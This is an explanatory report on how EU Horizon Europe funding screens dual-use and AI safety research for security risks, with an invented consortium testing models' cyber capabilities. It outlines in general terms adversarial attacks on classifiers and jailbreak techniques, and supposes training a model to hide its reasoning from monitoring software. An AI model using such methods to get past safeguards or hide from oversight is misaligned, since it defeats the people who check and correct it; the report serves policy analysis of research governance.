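# Security scrutiny of dual-use AI projects in EU research funding

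## EU research grants, dual-use work and AI safety research

Horizon Europe is the European Union's research and innovation funding programme for 2021–2027. It funds universities, companies and public bodies, mostly through grants, for work on subjects from cancer to satellites. Every applicant answers yes/no security questions, and security experts from national governments review some proposals before grants are signed. These checks are meant to protect classified information and prevent criminals or terrorists from using research results.

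AI safety and robustness research aims to make AI systems reliable, secure against attack and free of harmful behaviour. Much of it involves looking for weaknesses, and a description clear enough for a developer to repair a weakness is often enough for someone else to exploit it. AI safety projects can therefore fall under the same security check as research on explosives or border control. Two questions for funders and researchers are how often the check catches AI safety projects and whether it protects hazardous findings or mostly adds paperwork.

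### From a topic to a grant agreement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021) establishes Horizon Europe and gives it €86.1 billion over seven years. This excludes defence research, which has its own fund. The European Commission's *HE Programme Guide* (2025) puts the total at about €95.5 billion, including pandemic-recovery money and a further top-up.

More than half of the €86.1 billion goes to research on problems that the EU has chosen, in six thematic "clusters". The rest supports innovative companies, countries with weaker research systems, and basic research that scientists propose themselves. The clusters closest to AI safety are Cluster 3, for civil security, and Cluster 4, for digital technology, industry and space. By early January 2026, Cluster 3 had 194 signed grants worth €820 million and Cluster 4 had 1,169 worth €8.4 billion, according to the European Commission's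 *Annual Report on Research and Technological Development Activities of the European Union* (2026). Cluster 3 therefore accounts for about 1% of the programme's 19,456 signed grants.

A grant begins when the Commission, the EU's executive, publishes a work programme listing the subjects it wants to fund, called topics. It groups topics into calls, each with a deadline. Between 2021 and 2025 it issued 787 calls covering 3,061 topics. Applicants normally form a consortium of at least three organisations from three different countries and write a proposal. Part A of the proposal is an online form for administrative details and the security questions. Part B is the technical description, usually up to 40 pages.

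Independent experts then score the proposals on excellence, impact and quality of implementation, and rank them within each topic. Under the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026), which set the common conditions for most calls, applicants learn the result about five months after the deadline and sign about eight months after it. Grant preparation takes place between those dates, and an invitation to it does not guarantee funding. About 14% of eligible proposals have succeeded so far.

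The process ends with a grant agreement, a contract that fixes the budget, the starting date and the deliverables, which are the reports, datasets, tools and other outputs that the project must hand in. Security restrictions usually apply to individual deliverables, so a project can publish nine reports and restrict access to a tenth.

The Commission's research department (DG Research and Innovation) leads on the programme, and its home affairs department (DG HOME) decides which proposals from ordinary topics need the full security examination. Many of the grants are managed by executive agencies, which the Commission created to run its programmes. The European Research Executive Agency (REA) handles Cluster 3, and the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA) handles much of Cluster 4. The agency or department that signs and manages a grant is its "granting authority", and its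 staff do the first check for security issues in proposals from ordinary topics. The Commission chairs the group of national experts. Official accounts of the experts' power differ slightly. According to HaDEA's *Measures concerning security sensitive or classified content*, a web page for applicants to its space calls, national security authorities decide which parts of a project need protection. According to the Commission's programme guide, the experts give an opinion and recommendations, which then become conditions of the grant.

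### Three meanings of "dual-use"

"Dual-use" most commonly describes technology that serves both civil and military ends. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021) uses the term this way, for generic technologies that can meet the needs of both kinds of user. Much of AI fits that description. For example, a method that keeps an image-recognition system working in fog is useful for both delivery vans and military drones.

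"Dual-use" has a narrower meaning in export-control law. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 lists goods, software and technology that generally need a licence before they leave the EU, and whether something is a "dual-use item" depends largely on whether it is on that list. Applicants to Horizon Europe must declare that they will obey these rules if their project involves such items. The 2021 guidance note still cites the older Regulation 428/2009, but the application form now cites the 2021 regulation, judging by the wording copied from it in the blog post *Is developing materials for defence purposes an eligible topic for MSCA* (2024).

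People also use "dual-use" for research whose results could be used to cause harm, whether or not the military is involved. "Misuse" is the clearer word, and the European Commission uses it in its *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021). The note lists research that could serve crime or terrorism, or lead to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also lists surveillance tools that could curtail civil liberties, and profiling technology that could help people to harass or stigmatise a minority. Applicants must report the crime, terrorism and weapons risks in the security part of the form. Other kinds of misuse go in the ethics part, which is used for a separate review.

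A project can meet one of these descriptions without the others. For example, a team might use a thermal camera to spot forest fires. The camera may be on the export-control list, so shipping it to a partner outside the EU may need a licence, but the project's purpose is civil and its results are harmless. A team that finds a way to make a public chatbot explain how to build a bomb has no military user and probably nothing on the control list, but its result is plainly open to misuse, so only the misuse questions would flag the project.

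The Commission's misuse note mentions AI only in connection with the ethics review. It tells applicants to build ethical principles into their AI systems from the design stage, but does not suggest that an attack on an AI system might belong under security.

### The civil-applications rule

Article 7(1) of the Horizon Europe regulation requires that research under the programme have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The Commission's original proposal of June 2018 called for a focus on civil applications, but not an exclusive one. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the stricter wording during negotiations.

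The Commission will not fund research intended for military use, but it will fund work on a technology that an army could also use, as long as the project aims at a civil application. Military organisations may take part in projects that meet this condition. The Commission's note lists the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the Italian defence ministry as past participants, and mentions navies, which in some countries also do search and rescue. Applicants declare that their project is civil, the scientific evaluators check the claim, and later project reviews can check it again. The 2026–2027 conditions bar universities under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Commission cites the civil-only mandate as one of its grounds.

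In December 2025, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* made one exception by opening the EIC Accelerator, a Horizon Europe scheme for start-ups and smaller companies, to innovations with potential dual-use applications. It also allowed investment in critical defence technologies through a related scheme for companies that are scaling up. According to The Brussels Times article *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*, grants can reach €2.5 million and equity investments €30 million, and AI is among the eligible fields. The exception does not cover research consortia in Clusters 3 and 4, and the rule for the years after 2027 depends on separate negotiations.

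The civil rule is a weak filter for AI safety research because it sorts projects by purpose. University researchers who test whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice have an entirely civil aim, but the method they develop may work on every chatbot of the same kind. A separate provision, Article 20, covers security and is the basis for the questions on the form and the examination by national experts.

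### Why AI safety research can produce hazardous findings

In the Commission's misuse note, the example closest to an AI safety finding is a study that identifies shortcomings in the security systems of certain airports. The airports can use the findings to fix the shortcomings, but an attacker could use them to plan an attack. *Security Appraisal* (Misiak, 2026), a set of DG HOME slides for Cluster 3 applicants, likewise gives gaps and vulnerabilities in existing systems as an example of security-sensitive information. A working attack on an AI system in everyday use seems to fit that description, but this is an inference, since neither document mentions attacks on AI models.

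One such finding is a way to make a classifier fail. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "weapon" or "no weapon" for an X-ray image of a suitcase. Robustness researchers look for small changes to the input that flip the answer. If they can see inside the model, they calculate which pixels influence the output most and adjust those, often too slightly for a person to notice. If they cannot, they may query the system many times, or build the attack on a similar model, since attacks often work on more than one model. Smugglers could use these attacks to get weapons past a scanner, but its manufacturer can also use them to improve it. Engineers can add the altered images to the training data with the correct labels, retrain the model and count how many attacks still succeed. If they test only weak attacks, the scanner can look more robust than it is.

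Other researchers look for methods that defeat a model's safeguards. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse certain requests, and many also put separate filters around them. A "jailbreak" is an input that gets past these safeguards and obtains a forbidden answer. It may disguise the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or add a string of characters that an automated search has found to work. A general method is more hazardous than a single jailbreak because it keeps producing new ones after the developer blocks the old ones. It is also more useful to the developer, who can use it to generate thousands of attacks, train the model to resist them and test each new version against them. The harm from publication depends partly on where the model runs. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can fix it before the paper appears, but a developer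 that has released a model for download cannot recall the copies.

An evaluation that shows a dangerous capability is a different sort of result, because the model may be working as its developer intended. Evaluators test whether it can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network or guide a novice through producing a pathogen. They write tasks, give the model tools and try to draw out its best performance, since a weaker effort would understate the danger. A high score gives the developer a reason to delay release or strengthen safeguards, and gives governments evidence to act on. A would-be attacker could also use the score to choose a model. The tasks and prompting techniques are usually riskier to publish than the score, because they are closer to instructions. Evaluators also have reason to withhold the tasks because later models may be trained on the answers, which would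 make the test unreliable.

In all of these cases, much of the hazard comes from the technical details. A team can report that an attack works nine times out of ten without releasing the code that carries it out. The measures in the Commission's misuse note suit such cases fairly well, since they include publishing only part of the results and replacing real data with dummy data. However, other researchers may then be unable to check the claim or use it to build a defence.

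### Open science and the three labels

That drawback is greater in Horizon Europe than it would be in a secretive programme, because openness is the default. Article 14 of the regulation provides for open access to scientific publications and research data, with the data to be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". According to the Commission's annual report, projects have so far made 80.8% of their publications, datasets and software openly available. The report does not break down the reasons for withholding the rest. AI safety researchers have their own reasons to want openness. Publishing an attack lets every developer test for the same flaw, including developers the researchers do not know about, and outside scrutiny exposes defences that do not work. But publication is irreversible, and some users will never install the fix. Article 14 does not specify how much information about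 a given attack should be withheld, so each project has to decide for each deliverable.

The answer is one of three labels. "Public" (PU) means fully open. "Sensitive" (SEN) means unclassified but with limited circulation, and Misiak's definition ranges from trade secrets and results awaiting a patent to security-sensitive information. If material is labelled SEN for security reasons, only the consortium, the Commission and approved people with a need to know may see it, and any wider disclosure needs the Commission's written approval. "Classified" is for information whose disclosure could harm the interests of the EU or its member states. It has four levels, and Horizon Europe does not fund projects at the highest. A project may produce classified material, but HaDEA tells applicants never to put any in the proposal. SEN is the hardest label for outsiders to interpret, because it can cover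 either a company's trade secret or a working attack on a border scanner.

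## The security check on a grant proposal, step by step

The legal basis for the security check is Article 20 of the Horizon Europe regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021). Projects must follow EU and national security rules, especially those that protect classified information. Where appropriate, applicants must identify the security issues in their proposals, and the Commission or another funding body must scrutinise proposals that raise such issues. Organisations that will handle classified information need clearance from their national authorities before that work starts. The Commission may also check on projects later, and may at any time reject or terminate one that breaks the security rules.

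Article 20 does not define a "security issue" or mention misuse, and half of its eight paragraphs are about classified information. The Commission sets out the details in application forms, guidance notes and slides for applicants and their advisers. It calls the process the security appraisal, which has four stages before the grant: self-assessment, pre-screening, screening and scrutiny. Fundable proposals under topics the Commission has flagged as security sensitive go straight from self-assessment to scrutiny.

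In this invented example, a Finnish university, a Czech software company and a Portuguese research institute want to test language models for dangerous cyber capabilities. They will write 150 tasks, such as breaking into a copy of a hospital booking system on an isolated network, and build software that lets a model run commands, read the results and try again. They will then report how many tasks each model completes. The four deliverables are the scores, the tasks, the software and a guide for model developers. The partners apply under a Cluster 4 topic on trustworthy AI that has no security flag, and HaDEA would manage the grant.

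### The self-assessment

The security questions below are slightly shortened from the European Commission's *Standard Application Form (HE EIC Support for Ukrainian tech SMEs and startups)* (2025). The Commission's form for another scheme, EIC Transition, contains the same questions.

| Part of the table | Main questions | Follow-up after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| EU classified information (EUCI) | Does this activity involve information or materials requiring protection against unauthorised disclosure? | Will it use classified information as background? Will it generate EU classified results? |
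| | Does it involve participants from non-EU countries who need access to EUCI? | Do those countries have a security of information agreement with the EU? |
| Misuse | Does this activity have the potential for misuse of results? | Does it provide knowledge, materials and technologies that could be channelled into crime or terrorism? Could it result in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or the means to deliver them? |
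| Other security issues | Does this activity involve information or materials subject to national security restrictions? | Please specify (up to 1,000 characters) |
| | Are there any other security issues? | Please specify (up to 1,000 characters) |

"Background" means information the project will use that a government, an international organisation or the EU has already classified. Applicants need permission from whoever classified it before using it. If they answer "yes" to any question, they give the page of the proposal that discusses the issue and describe, in up to 5,000 characters, how they will solve or avoid it.

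The misuse question is the most important one for AI safety research and also the vaguest. The form sets no threshold for how likely or serious the misuse must be. Almost any result in computer security could be misused, so applicants have to decide for themselves what counts.

The European Commission's misuse note suggests that applicants consider what would happen if their materials, methods or knowledge "ended up in the wrong hands", and whether these could serve purposes other than the intended ones. They should also ask whether the results could cause harm if someone modified or enhanced them, whether the results could damage the security of "individuals, groups or states", and which risks will outlast the project. Applicants who find a risk must explain it, describe how they will prevent or reduce it, detail the laws that apply, and attach any authorisations they need.

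The note has two worked examples, the airport study and a laboratory that reconstructs an extinct virus. Neither involves software. The European Commission published the first version in November 2015, during Horizon 2020, the predecessor to Horizon Europe. The Commission's *Explanatory note on potential misuse of research*, from the same period, was meant to help evaluators and Commission staff, as well as applicants, recognise misuse.

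For the invented consortium, most of the table is easy to fill in. Its tasks use published software flaws, so it answers "no" on classified information and national restrictions. It also answers "no" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The question about crime is harder, because software that helps a model break into a test network could help it break into a real one, which points to "yes". The partners could persuade themselves to answer "no" because their purpose is defensive, the flaws are public and criminals already have their own tools, but the misuse note makes that answer hard to defend. Its questions are about what other people could do with the results, whatever the researchers intend.

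The partners also have practical reasons to prefer "no", since a "yes" brings more reviewers and possibly restrictions on what they can publish. But applicants declare that the information in the proposal is correct and complete, and according to the form, false statements may lead to administrative sanctions. That threat is probably weak here, because a judgement about "potential" is difficult to prove false unless the applicants wrote down that they knew it was wrong.

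### Pre-screening and screening

*Security Appraisal Procedure* (Chondrogianni, 2021), by a legal officer at DG HOME, is the most detailed public account of who decides what. For proposals under unflagged topics, the first step is pre-screening, which "qualified staff" of the granting authority do during the scientific evaluation or soon afterwards. They pre-screen a proposal if the applicants answered "yes" to at least one security question, or if the applicants answered "no" to all of them but the staff noticed a security issue.

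DG HOME then screens every pre-screened proposal and decides whether to send it to the national experts. A granting authority such as HaDEA therefore cannot close a case by itself once it has opened one, even if its official thinks a "yes" is overcautious.

DG HOME checks whether the proposal is "very likely" to raise security issues that call for protective measures. Chondrogianni used that wording in 2021, and the Commission repeated it in November 2025, but Misiak's slides from March 2026 have only "likely". Read literally, more proposals would go to the experts under the newer wording, but it may be a looser summary of the same test.

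If the hypothetical consortium answers "yes" on misuse, its proposal therefore gets at least two security reviews before anyone signs a grant. HaDEA staff read the partners' explanation and pass the case to DG HOME. Officials there might decide that tasks based on published flaws need no special measures, which would end the check and let grant preparation continue. They might instead decide the software is hazardous enough for the national experts to examine.

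If the consortium answers "no" to every question, the proposal gets neither review unless HaDEA staff spot the problem. They probably would if the title contained "dangerous cyber capabilities", but they could easily miss it if the title were "Reliable evaluation of language-model agents" and the break-in tasks first appeared on page 23. Chondrogianni does not explain how staff look for undeclared issues, or whether they read every proposal for this purpose.

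If nobody questions a "no" answer, the grant agreement has no security section. The partners then decide for themselves whether to restrict the tasks and the software, and the programme's default is to publish. Article 20 still applies to them, and the Commission can still carry out a security check during or after the project. But no security official has looked at the research plan, and the grant agreement contains no security measure that the Commission could enforce.

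### Flagged topics and the change from Horizon 2020

The Commission flags some topics as security sensitive in the work programme. Every fundable proposal under a flagged topic skips pre-screening and screening and goes directly to the national experts, whatever the applicants answered. Misiak notes that most Cluster 3 topics are flagged. Martínez-Garcia's *Apectos de Seguridad e información confidencial*, a presentation by Spain's contact point for Cluster 3 applicants, also lists some space topics and some information-technology topics, such as quantum technology.

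Applicants under flagged topics must also write a security section in Part B, giving more detail on any sensitive or classified information and on the people who will look after it. Official advice differs on whether other applicants must do the same. Martínez-Garcia tells applicants to complete the section if they answer "yes" to any question in Part A. According to the Commission's slides, only applicants under flagged topics must do so. Applicants fill in the template, the European Commission's *Information on security issues (Security section)* (2022), with their proposal if it is part of the application form, and it does not count towards the page limit. Otherwise, the Commission supplies it during grant preparation. The consortium in the example could therefore answer "yes", write only its 5,000 characters, and receive the full template months later.

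In Horizon 2020, the Commission checked only proposals submitted to topics it had flagged as sensitive, according to *Security Scrutiny*, a page of advice for Israeli applicants from the Israel Innovation Authority. Horizon Europe extended the self-assessment to all proposals. Under the old system, the invented project would have had no security check, however hazardous its tasks, because the Commission had not flagged its topic, which is about trustworthy AI.

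The new system is better suited to AI safety research, because hazardous work can turn up under topics with harmless titles. It also depends much more on applicants. The Commission decides whether to flag a topic before anyone applies, and applicants cannot avoid a flag by ticking "no". Under an unflagged topic, the Commission mostly relies on researchers to report themselves, and those who have never thought of their work as a security matter are the least likely to do so.

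The security check is also limited to proposals that have scored above the quality threshold and that the European Commission is considering for funding, according to the Commission's *Security Appraisal Procedure* (2025), a set of slides for national advisers on legal and financial questions. This saves the experts from reading thousands of proposals that will never receive money. However, a team with a weak proposal and a dangerous idea gets no security advice from the EU and can carry on with other funding.

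### What the national experts do

The experts form the Security Scrutiny Group. Martínez-Garcia counts 58 of them, from the EU's member states, and most of them work for a national security authority or a ministry such as home affairs or justice. They review proposals after the scientific evaluation, which they do not repeat, and in parallel with the ethics experts. They identify security concerns, work out whether the project will use or produce sensitive or classified information, check whether the applicants have dealt with these issues properly, and recommend further measures if they have not.

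Martínez-Garcia's slides list sensitive subjects and kinds of result that are likely to draw attention. The subjects are explosives and weapons of mass destruction, infrastructure, border security, intelligent surveillance, terrorism and organised crime, digital security, and space. The kinds of result include threat assessments, vulnerability assessments, technical specifications, capability assessments and scenarios based on real incidents. The invented project fits "digital security". Its scores are loosely capability assessments, but the phrase probably refers to the capabilities of police forces or border guards rather than those of a language model.

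The public slides do not list the experts' specialisms. A specialist in protecting classified documents may be an excellent judge of a border-control project but struggle to tell a routine jailbreak from an attack that works on every major model. The group may well include people who can tell the difference, since national security authorities often work closely with cyber agencies, but there is no public evidence either way.

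### The three outcomes

The experts' review can end in three ways. In the simplest case, they find no security concern, so the grant agreement has no security section and the project has no extra duties. The invented consortium could then publish all four deliverables under the normal open-science rules.

A list of requirements, which the experts set out in a summary report, is more demanding for the project. They may tell the project to limit the circulation of particular deliverables, classify some of them at a given level, or set up an advisory board that watches for security problems. If anything is classified, the project must also appoint a security officer. According to Martínez-Garcia, the experts may also require security training for staff or a change to the scope of a work package, which is one of the project's blocks of tasks. The experts can therefore influence the research itself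 as well as what happens to the results.

These requirements go into the security section of Annex 1, the part of the grant agreement that describes the project, and become contractual obligations. According to the Israel Innovation Authority, the project must act at once on any that must be in place before signature. For those that apply later, the Commission's grant system relabels existing deliverables and adds security deliverables and a separate work package. A project that breaches its obligations may lose some or all of its grant, according to the European Commission's misuse note.

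For the invented consortium, the experts might leave the scores public, label the tasks and the software SEN, and ask for a board with a member from a national cyber agency. The SEN label would make it harder to share the tasks with the companies that need them most, because the companies whose models failed the tasks are outside the consortium. Martínez-Garcia says that restricted deliverables can go to a group of stakeholders with an established need to know if the project identifies the group in advance. The partners would do well to name the main model developers in the proposal, or they may have to ask for permission while a dangerous flaw remains unfixed.

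Finally, the experts may conclude that the proposal is too sensitive to fund, and the Commission rejects it. The reason may be the sensitivity of the information itself, or that the applicants lack the experience, skills or authorisations to handle classified information at the level required. In the second case, a different team might receive funding for the same research. The invented consortium would be at risk if the experts wanted to classify its software and none of the partners had worked with classified material.

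Rejecting a proposal keeps EU money out of hazardous work, but it may do little to contain the hazard. Without a grant agreement there is no Annex 1, and Article 20 applies only to projects within the programme. The consortium could look for money elsewhere and publish the software online, subject to national law and export rules. Funding the project under strict conditions could therefore do more to keep a dangerous result out of circulation than rejecting it.

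Under Article 29 of the regulation, applicants must receive the reasons for a rejection. Article 30 lets them request a review within 30 days if they think the Commission applied the evaluation procedure incorrectly. The article mentions the evaluation of proposals but not security scrutiny, so it is unclear whether applicants can request a review of a refusal on security grounds.

### Protecting secrets or preventing misuse

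The Commission's slides are inconsistent about what the scrutiny is for. The November 2025 slides give its scope as protecting EU classified information, and add in brackets "no ethics assessment, no dual-use, no restrictions". Misiak's slides, from just over three months later, give its purpose as assessing and addressing potential misuse of project results, such as results that could help criminals or terrorists.

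The difference matters for AI safety because most of the field's hazardous findings are unlikely to qualify as EUCI. A prompt that makes a chatbot write convincing fraud emails may cost thousands of people their savings without giving any EU authority a reason to classify it. If the experts' job is to prevent misuse, and not only to protect EUCI, they have to consider what a criminal gang would do with the invented consortium's software before they pass it, even if they have decided not to classify it.

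The narrow version is hard to take literally, because the same November slides list "misuse of information" among the objectives of the security appraisal and include both sensitive and classified information in the experts' tasks. The first requirement they list is a limit on the circulation of deliverables for security reasons, which is the SEN label used for material that is not classified.

The Commission aimed to prevent misuse before 2026. Chondrogianni described this purpose in almost the same words in 2021 and gave results that could damage critical infrastructure as an example. Misiak's version omits that example, although it would have suited the hospital-network tasks well.

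One account may describe the purpose of the check, which is to prevent misuse, and the other its main method, which is to control information. If so, "no dual-use" means the experts should leave questions of civil and military use to others, and "no ethics assessment" means the same for ethics. "No restrictions" could refer to limits on which countries may take part, which the work programme sets separately. The slides do not explain any of these phrases, so this is an interpretation. It fits the form, where a "yes" on misuse starts the process even if the applicants expect no classified information.

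It is not entirely clear how the experts behave in practice. Commission slides could be cited to support either an expert who follows the November description, finds nothing to classify and moves on, or one who might spend an hour thinking about how the software could help a ransomware gang.

### What the ethics appraisal covers

Every proposal also goes through an ethics check under Article 19 of the regulation, which has a firmer legal basis than the security check under Article 20. Article 19 requires systematic screening of proposals, while Article 20 requires scrutiny "where appropriate". The Commission must reject or terminate a project that is ethically unacceptable, but only "may" do so with one that breaks the security rules. Article 19 also requires the Commission to make its ethics procedures transparent while keeping their content confidential. Article 20 imposes no such duty,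 which may be one reason the security procedure is harder to study.

*Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026) describes the stages of the appraisal. Applicants complete a table with nine headings, including human participants, personal data, animals and AI, and explain any "yes" answers. Ethics experts then screen the proposals on the main and reserve funding lists. They clear those without issues, flag those with issues that the researchers can handle under existing law, and send serious or complex cases to a fuller assessment by at least four outside experts. These cases include intrusive data collection, such as some forms of web-crawling, and covert research that could harm participants.

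The assessment panel can clear a project, clear it with conditions or ask for more information. It can also require an independent ethics adviser or a further check during the project. A proposal can be declared ethically unacceptable only after a second assessment, which the Commission reserves for exceptional cases where the experts cannot draw up suitable conditions.

The ethics appraisal has also received more attention than the security appraisal in the programme's official review, the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025). The chapter on simplification measures has a heading for the ethics appraisal, alongside headings for lump-sum funding and the blind evaluation of proposals, but the table of contents has none for the security appraisal.

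None of the nine ethics headings covers dual-use or military research. Applicants address these subjects only in the declaration on civil use and export control near the start of the application form, and they do not have to describe how an army might use their results. The invented consortium can make this declaration honestly, since it wants to help developers build safer models.

The ethics experts consider only some kinds of misuse. Fernandez-Ranada treats misuse as relevant to all nine headings, but follows the misuse note in leaving crime, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction to the security screening.

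The form has one ethics question on AI, which covers the development, deployment or use of any AI-based system. Applicants who answer "yes" explain whether the system could raise concerns about human rights and values. Fernandez-Ranada's advice on how to answer is almost entirely about discrimination. Applicants should explain how they will avoid bias and stigma, for example by checking whether a system's output changes when only a person's sex or ethnicity changes. They should also make sure the interface works equally well for different users. The slides do not cover jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities or models that evade human control.

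The invented consortium would probably pass the ethics appraisal easily. It answers "yes" to the question about AI and explains that its tests involve no human participants, that the patient records in its fake hospital are made up, and that the AI will not make decisions about anyone. These answers are true, but they don't address the software's ability to break into networks.

### What can fall between the two checks

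The most obvious gap appears when the consortium answers "no" on misuse. The ethics experts may notice the break-in tasks, but they are instructed to leave criminal misuse to the security screening, and no screening takes place if HaDEA's staff have missed the tasks. Fernandez-Ranada does not describe a formal way for ethics experts to refer a case to DG HOME. They could still alert the granting authority, which can pre-screen a proposal even if every answer is "no", but this depends on an individual expert deciding to raise something outside the brief.

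The form's misuse questions also do not clearly cover hostile states. They mention crime, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. A foreign intelligence service that used the consortium's software against a European ministry might be committing a crime, but an applicant thinking of burglars and terrorists could easily overlook this kind of misuse. The civil-applications rule does not help, because it concerns the project's purpose. The misuse note has a question about the security of states that is broad enough to cover espionage, but the form has no equivalent.

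Some research could cause harm without anyone intending it. Suppose the consortium also trained a model to hide its reasoning from its monitoring software, to find out whether the software would detect this. If the model or the training method spread, other systems might become harder to supervise. This risk has little to do with crime or discrimination. The closest question is in the ethics table, under environment, health and safety, where applicants say whether they use "substances or processes" that may harm humans, including through later use of the results. An AI researcher would have to read that phrase broadly for it to cover a training method.

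Both tables end with a question about "other" issues, which lets applicants report each of these risks and gives reviewers grounds to consider them, but neither table prompts applicants to think of them. A biologist who works with a dangerous virus will find several questions that plainly apply, while an AI safety researcher has to recognise the hazard unaided and then decide which table it belongs in. The European Commission's misuse note allows applicants to use both. For the invented consortium, the safest course is to answer "yes" on misuse in the security table, describe the break-in software there, and repeat the description under "other ethics issues", so that both groups of experts can see it.

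## How many proposals are checked, and how much time it takes

In 2023 the European Commission screened 118 Horizon Europe proposals for security issues and sent 20 of them to the national experts. It had screened 68 in 2022. These figures come from a single line in the Commission's annual research report for 2023, which has no breakdown by field and no information on what the experts decided.

### What the counts show

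By the end of 2023, the Commission had received 63,898 eligible proposals and selected 11,026 for funding. It screened 186 proposals in 2022 and 2023, equal to 0.3% of the eligible proposals and 1.7% of those selected. The 1.7% is more useful because officials check only proposals with a chance of funding, but it is approximate. The 11,026 include selections from 2021, for which the report has no screening figure, and officials may also have screened reserve-list proposals that never received a grant. The missing 2021 figure is probably small, since the programme started late and most of its early calls closed that autumn.

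Screening became more common in 2023. The European Commission had selected 7,108 proposals by the end of 2022, according to its report for that year, so it selected about 3,900 more in 2023. It screened 68 proposals in 2022, about 1% of the first group, and 118 in 2023, about 3% of the second. Some of the rise may come from the mix of grants. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which fund researchers' training and mobility, supplied 38% of the first group but less than 7% of the second, and most of these grants probably raise no security questions. Without them, the rate still doubles, from about 1.5% to 3.2%. Applicants may have answered "yes" more often, or staff at the granting authorities may have become better at noticing problems. If the staff did improve, they probably missed some hazardous proposals in 2022.

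Even the 2023 rate is low. If the 118 are a complete count, the applicants for roughly 97% of the proposals selected that year either applied under a flagged topic or answered "no" to every question, and nobody at the granting authority objected. Research on heat pumps or medieval manuscripts gives no reason to answer "yes". But the programme also funds a great deal of computing and biotechnology, and the misuse question is very broad, so many applicants probably read it narrowly.

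DG HOME sent 20 of the 118 screened proposals (17%) to the experts and apparently cleared the other 98 itself. This could mean that applicants and granting authorities are cautious and refer many harmless projects, or that DG HOME is too willing to let projects through. For the 98, the check probably required little more than an explanation in the form and some waiting, while the burden on the other 20 depends on what the experts decided.

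The counts give only a rough upper limit for AI. Cluster 4 had about 340 selected proposals in 2023. The 20 proposals that went to the experts would equal about 6% of that number if they had all come from Cluster 4, and the 118 screened proposals would equal about 35%. The true shares are almost certainly lower, because health, energy and start-up projects can raise security issues too. AI safety projects are presumably a small part of the cluster, so they could account for most of the 20 or none of them.

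### Flagged topics are probably missing from the count

The annual report is unclear on whether the 20 include proposals under flagged topics, which skip screening, but the Cluster 3 figures suggest that they do not.

The Commission had selected 51 Cluster 3 proposals by the end of 2022 and 94 by the end of 2023, an increase of 43. If more than half of the 43 came under flagged topics, as Misiak's description of the cluster suggests, the experts examined at least 22 from this cluster alone, which is already more than 20. Any proposals from flagged space and quantum topics, and any that DG HOME referred from ordinary topics, would add to that number. The 20 are therefore probably only the referrals, and the experts probably examined more than 40 proposals that year.

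This estimate may be wrong because Misiak was describing the 2026 topics, and the Commission may have flagged fewer topics in the calls that produced the 2023 grants. If the estimate is right, at least half of the experts' cases came from topics the Commission had flagged in advance, and the rest came from the self-reporting system that Horizon Europe introduced.

The check is uncommon even when the flagged topics are included. If officials had examined all 94 Cluster 3 proposals as well as the 186 they screened, the total would be about 2.5% of the proposals selected by the end of 2023. This figure leaves out a small number of flagged projects in Cluster 4.

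The European Commission's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 do not update the count. The part of the 2024 report on economic security covers other measures, such as a planned platform to help universities assess the risks of international collaborations. The equivalent part of the 2025 report is mostly about defence and dual-use innovation. The Commission selected about 10,300 more proposals in those two years. At the 2023 rate, DG HOME would have screened around 300 of them, but this estimate is based on one year, and the rate had just tripled.

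### How long grants take

A check that clears most proposals can still be a burden if many projects have to wait for it. The European Commission's *Evaluation support study on Horizon Europe's contribution to a Resilient Europe* (2024) contains data on waiting times. Consultants and academics prepared it for the programme's interim evaluation, using administrative records from June 2023.

The table gives average times in days, with the Commission's targets in the first row. The Horizon 2020 figures are for the comparable parts of that programme in its first two years, 2014 and 2015.

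| | Deadline to result | Result to signature | Deadline to signature | Deadline to signature, Horizon 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 152 | 91 | 243 | 243 |
| Cluster 1 (health) | 112 | 123 | 232 | 186 |
| Cluster 3 (civil security) | 128 | 127 | 262 | 226 |
| All six clusters | 112 | 129 | 238 | 194 |
| Whole programme | 155 | 107 | 273 | 250 |

The two stages do not add up exactly to the total, probably because the first average includes unsuccessful proposals.

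Cluster 3 grants took 19 days longer than the target and about 25 days longer than grants across the six clusters as a group. They were faster than the programme average of 273 days, but that is a less useful comparison because it includes schemes outside the clusters, where applicants wait much longer for a result.

According to the study's main report, 33% of Cluster 3 grants were signed within the target time, compared with 63% for the six clusters and 41% for the whole programme. However, a chart in the European Commission's annexes to the study appears to show 72% for Cluster 3. The two documents may have used different totals. Cluster 3 had 97 funded projects in June 2023, but only 54 had signed their grants. Thirty-nine on-time grants out of 54 would be 72%, and 32 out of 97 would be 33%, so the main report may have counted unsigned grants as late. That would understate the cluster's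 performance, because many of the unsigned grants were not yet due. The latest call in the data closed on 23 November 2022, which gave the Commission until late July 2023 to sign.

The average of 262 days also seems to cover only the first round of Cluster 3 calls, since the number of signed grants, 54, matches the number of projects funded from the 2021 calls. Officials and applicants were new to the programme then, and later rounds may have gone faster or slower.

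### Whether the security check causes the delay

Grants take longer to award than they did under Horizon 2020, when the Commission checked only proposals under flagged topics. The average time rose by 36 days in civil security and 43 days across the six clusters together. The annexes use slightly different Horizon 2020 figures, which give an increase of 54 days across the clusters. In both versions, the increase was smaller in civil security than in the clusters as a group.

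Extending the check to ordinary topics cannot explain much of the general increase, because it affects too few proposals. Even if all 118 proposals screened in 2023 had come from the six clusters, they would be about 10% of the proposals selected there that year. To raise the average by 43 days, each would have had to wait more than 400 days longer than before. Filling in the form does not affect the average, since applicants do that before the deadline.

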